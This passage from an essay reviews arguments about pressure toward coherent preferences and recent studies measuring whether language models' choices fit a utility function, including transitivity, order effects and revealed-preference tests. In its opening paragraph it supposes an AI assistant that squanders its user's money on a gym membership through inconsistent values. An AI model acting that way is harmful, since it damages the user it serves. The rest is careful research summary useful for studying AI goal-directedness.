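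Grace's other reply is that an agent's internal motives can give it a reason to change, even if an observer could make sense of its behaviour. She imagines an assistant that handles a gym membership and ends up giving away its user's money for nothing. An observer could explain this by saying that the assistant likes talking to the gym's sales bot. But if it in fact wants its user to have both money and a good membership, and weighs the two differently from one comparison to the next, it has a reason to change. Grace compares two couples sitting in parked cars. One couple is enjoying the stop, while the other can't agree whether to go to the mountains or the sea. Both cars are still for now, but we should expect only the second to drive off once the argument is over.

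Grace doesn't claim to know how strong the pressure towards coherence is. Humans still make Allais's choices after hundreds of thousands of years, and the argument may not apply at all to a system with nothing inside it like preferences. She also only guesses that removing inconsistencies tends to make agents pursue goals in the ordinary sense. Byrnes's AI, which values both paperclips and human control, is a reason to doubt this, because its preferences are already coherent and so the pressure gives it no reason to drop either value. Shah replied that Grace was answering an argument he hadn't meant to make.

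### Asking language models what they prefer

Whether today's systems have anything like preferences is partly an empirical question. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, will answer thousands of questions about what they would choose. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes, replying with only "A" or "B". The 500 outcomes included receiving a pet parrot and AIs gaining the legal right to own property. The researchers presented each pair in both orders and pooled the answers.

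They then fitted a utility function with some noise. Each outcome x has an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), and the probability that the model picks x over y is

Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If x is on average one unit better than y and each has a variance of one half, the model should pick x about 84% of the time.

The fit improved as models got larger. In the largest, fewer than 1% of triples formed a cycle, whereas random answers would produce cycles in a quarter of them. Larger models also came closer to valuing a lottery, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing, at its expected utility. The same was true of events with no stated probabilities. For example, the utility of a Democrat winning the 2028 presidential election was roughly the average of the utilities of each possible candidate winning, weighted by how likely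 they were to win. This is Jeffrey's averaging rule, although Mazeika and colleagues don't describe it that way.

The researchers treat larger models' more decisive answers as a sign of completeness. This is weak evidence, because the prompt doesn't let a model decline to choose. To find a preferential gap, they would have to slightly improve one option.

### Improving one of the options

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, varied the options. They took 100 of the outcomes and wrote seven versions of each, from least to most attractive. They compared every version with 30 unrelated statements, asking each question 20 times. If a model prefers the fifth version of an outcome to the fourth, it should choose the fifth over a given statement at least as often as it chooses the fourth over that statement.

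When the models compared two versions of one outcome directly, they agreed with the intended order 97.3% of the time. When they compared the versions with the unrelated statements instead, only 59.5% of the seven-step sequences rose or stayed level at every step. The table gives this percentage for the models that the researchers tested both with and without reasoning, in which the model works through the question before it answers.

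| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |

Larger models did not reliably score higher. Among the GPT-5.4 models, the mid-sized one scored highest both with and without reasoning. This counts against the claim that coherence grows with scale, though developers often train small models to imitate large ones, which makes the effect of size hard to isolate. Reasoning raised most of the models' scores, but not GLM-4.5's.

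The test counts even a fall from 90% to 80% as a failure, though the model still usually picks the same option and its preferences needn't form a cycle. But a model that ignores the improvements altogether passes, because its sequence never falls. Opus 4.6 scored best, but its average curve was notably flat. Ajayi and colleagues report that most choices were close to unanimous, so a flat sequence usually means that the improvements were too small to change a firm preference. A flat sequence near 50% might instead indicate a preferential gap.

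### What averaging hides

Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, asked five models which of two moral violations was worse. The violations fell under seven principles, such as loyalty and sanctity. The researchers used six sets of examples, from more to less severe, and presented each set in two orders, which gave 60 sets of choices across the five models.

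In 36 of the 60 sets, the model's majority choices across the pairs fitted a single ranking of the principles. This is far more than chance would produce, since random majorities among seven options fit a ranking about once in 416 times. But the model followed its ranking at least 90% of the time in every pair in only 8 sets. Presenting the same options in reverse order changed the ranking, or the pattern of violations, in 26 of 30 cases. In one case, the violation that Grok had ranked as worst became its second least bad.

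When the researchers averaged each model's answers over its 12 sets, four of the five models had a consistent ranking. Averaging can produce a consistent ranking even if none of the answers that go into it fit one.

| How often the model picks | One order | Reverse order | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 90% | 40% | 65% |
| B over C | 90% | 40% | 65% |
| A over C | 40% | 90% | 65% |

In the first column, the model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. In the second, the cycle is reversed. The averages rank A above B and B above C.

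This bears on *Utility Engineering*, which pooled answers from both orders of the options. Averaging can mislead, but it also cancels a simple habit of picking whichever option comes first. Wasson and colleagues call the averaged rankings an artefact, but the four models' rankings were nearly the same, which would be surprising if averaging alone had produced them. The models may share a rough ranking that the order and wording of the questions often override, so a user who asks only once may get an answer that doesn't match it.

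In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) looked for cycles without mixing orders or wordings, and still found more inconsistency than any single ranking with random noise could explain. When gpt-oss-20b had to choose which person a runaway car should hit, it chose an athlete over an executive and the executive over an old woman, but the old woman over the athlete.

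They propose that a model switches between several consistent rankings. Suppose it follows each of the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB a third of the time. It will then pick A over B two thirds of the time, and likewise B over C and C over A, although every answer comes from a consistent ranking. A mixture of rankings often predicted new answers better than one ranking did. The number of rankings needed varied a great deal. For the car dilemmas, Gemma 4 31B needed only one and gpt-oss-20b nearly four. Several models also needed more than one ranking for the populations of American cities, so inconsistent answers don't have to come from conflicting values.

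Wasson and colleagues found less support for mixtures, which fitted only 13 of their 60 sets. Their test, unlike Chawla and colleagues' model, did not allow for noise, which may explain some of the disagreement.

### Choices about money and risk

Models choose more coherently when the options are simple. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, had twelve models choose between investments described by an expected return and a measure of risk. The choices were almost perfectly transitive, and the models rejected options that were worse in both respects. But moving an option to another place on the menu could change how strongly a model favoured it, and so could adding a third option that was clearly worse.

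All twelve models avoided risk, to different degrees. The researchers also trained one model to have particular attitudes to risk, and its choices closely matched them. So a designer may be able to give a system a coherent preference, at least in a narrow area, without waiting for competition or self-correction to produce one.

Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, tested all four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and found that models violated them less often when they could reason. One small reasoning model, Qwen3-4B, took a gamble almost exactly when its expected value exceeded the sure amount on offer. But when prompted to feel afraid, it almost stopped gambling. A model's choices may be fairly coherent under each prompt, but we can't use its utilities under one prompt to predict its choices under another.

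### Tests taken from the theorems

The economist Isaiah Andrews (2026) proposes a more systematic approach in *Revealed Rationality*. Andrews notes that a theorem stating exactly when choices fit a utility function also provides a complete test of whether they do. Savage's theorem cannot provide such a test because it requires a ranking of every possible act, so Andrews picks three results that apply to a finite record of answers.

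Bruno de Finetti's theorem, the result behind the Dutch book argument, covers probabilities. Andrews measures incoherence by the largest profit a bookmaker could guarantee per dollar staked. The walker who lost 20 cents on two one-dollar tickets scores 0.1.

The economist Sydney Afriat's theorem covers purchases. Suppose a shopper has £10 to spend on each of two days. On Monday apples cost £1 and pears £2, and she buys 2 apples and 4 pears. On Tuesday the prices are swapped, and she buys 4 apples and 2 pears. On each day, she could have bought the other day's fruit for £8 and spent the remaining £2 on more. No utility function that increases with the amount of fruit fits both purchases.

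One purchase is revealed preferred to another if the shopper could have afforded the second when she bought the first, or if a chain of such comparisons links them. Afriat's condition is that if X is revealed preferred to Y, then X cost at least as much as Y on the day she bought Y. His theorem states that a finite list of purchases meets this condition exactly when some continuous, increasing utility function with diminishing returns makes each purchase the best she could afford.

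The link between the two is a set of numbers. For each day t we need a utility u(t) and a positive number λ(t) such that, for every other day s,

u(s) − u(t) ≤ λ(t) × (cost of day s's purchase at day t's prices − amount spent on day t).

For the shopper, the bracket is 8 − 10 = −2 on both days. Monday's purchase would have to be better than Tuesday's and Tuesday's better than Monday's, so no such numbers exist. When such numbers do exist, they define a utility function. A bundle's utility is the lowest value, across all days t, of u(t) + λ(t) × (the bundle's cost at day t's prices − what the shopper spent that day). Any bundle she could have afforded on day t then has a utility of at most u(t), which is the utility of the bundle she bought.

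Andrews measures how badly a list fails by shrinking the budgets in these comparisons until the contradiction disappears. For the shopper, this happens when the budgets are at 80% of their original size, so the shopper's index is 0.8.

Federico Echenique and Kota Saito proved a theorem that can be used to test beliefs and tastes together. For example, an investor might buy some claims that pay £1 if it rains and others that pay £1 if it stays dry.

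| | Price of a rain claim | Price of a dry claim | Rain claims bought | Dry claims bought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First choice | £3 | £1 | 10 | 9 |
| Second choice | £1 | £2 | 1 | 2 |

Her choices pass Afriat's test, because on the second occasion she had only £5 and couldn't have afforded her first purchase. But suppose an extra pound is never worth more to her than the one before, and is worth the same to her in rain or dry weather. Then she would buy more rain claims than dry ones at three times the price only if she thought rain at least three times as likely as dry weather. Her second choice implies that she thinks dry weather at least twice as likely as rain. No single probability fits both choices, so she isn't maximising expected utility. Echenique and Saito have a more general version that covers people like the woman who needs a taxi, to whom money is worth more in the rain.

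Andrews suggests using these scores to evaluate models and to penalise incoherence during training, since nobody has to supply the right answers. He reports no measurements of his own, but cites an earlier study in which GPT-3.5 averaged over 0.997 on the budget index, better than people did, although the study's tasks involved only two goods and few budgets. He knows of no study that has applied Echenique and Saito's test to a language model. He stresses that a model could pass every test and still have terrible aims.

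### Answers and actions

Nearly all of this evidence consists of answers to questions about hypothetical choices, such as whether a model would rather receive a parrot or some other gift. Mazeika and colleagues checked whether fitted utilities also predict answers to more open-ended questions, such as which painting in a museum the model would save from a fire. The largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time. That is well above chance when there are many options, but these choices are hypothetical too. Andrews also cites work by Yamin and colleagues, who found that the probabilities models state don't fully explain their decisions.

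A model's answers could mislead us about its actions in either direction. A model might rank 500 outcomes consistently and never do anything to bring them about. Another might answer inconsistently when limited to one letter but act consistently on a task lasting hours, because it can reason and the task gives it a goal. Wasson and colleagues read each model's choice from the first word fragment of its reply, before any reasoning, and they acknowledge that models sometimes reach different conclusions when they reason first.

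Inconsistent answers also don't establish that a model would lose anything. Andrews cites researchers who constructed Dutch books and money pumps from models' answers. But the recruit with the three contracts lost money only if he failed to look ahead or keep to a plan, and a list of pairwise preferences doesn't show whether a model would fail in either way. To test step 2 of the prediction, researchers would have to give a system resources it needs for a task, offer it a series of trades, and see whether it ends up with less than it could have kept.
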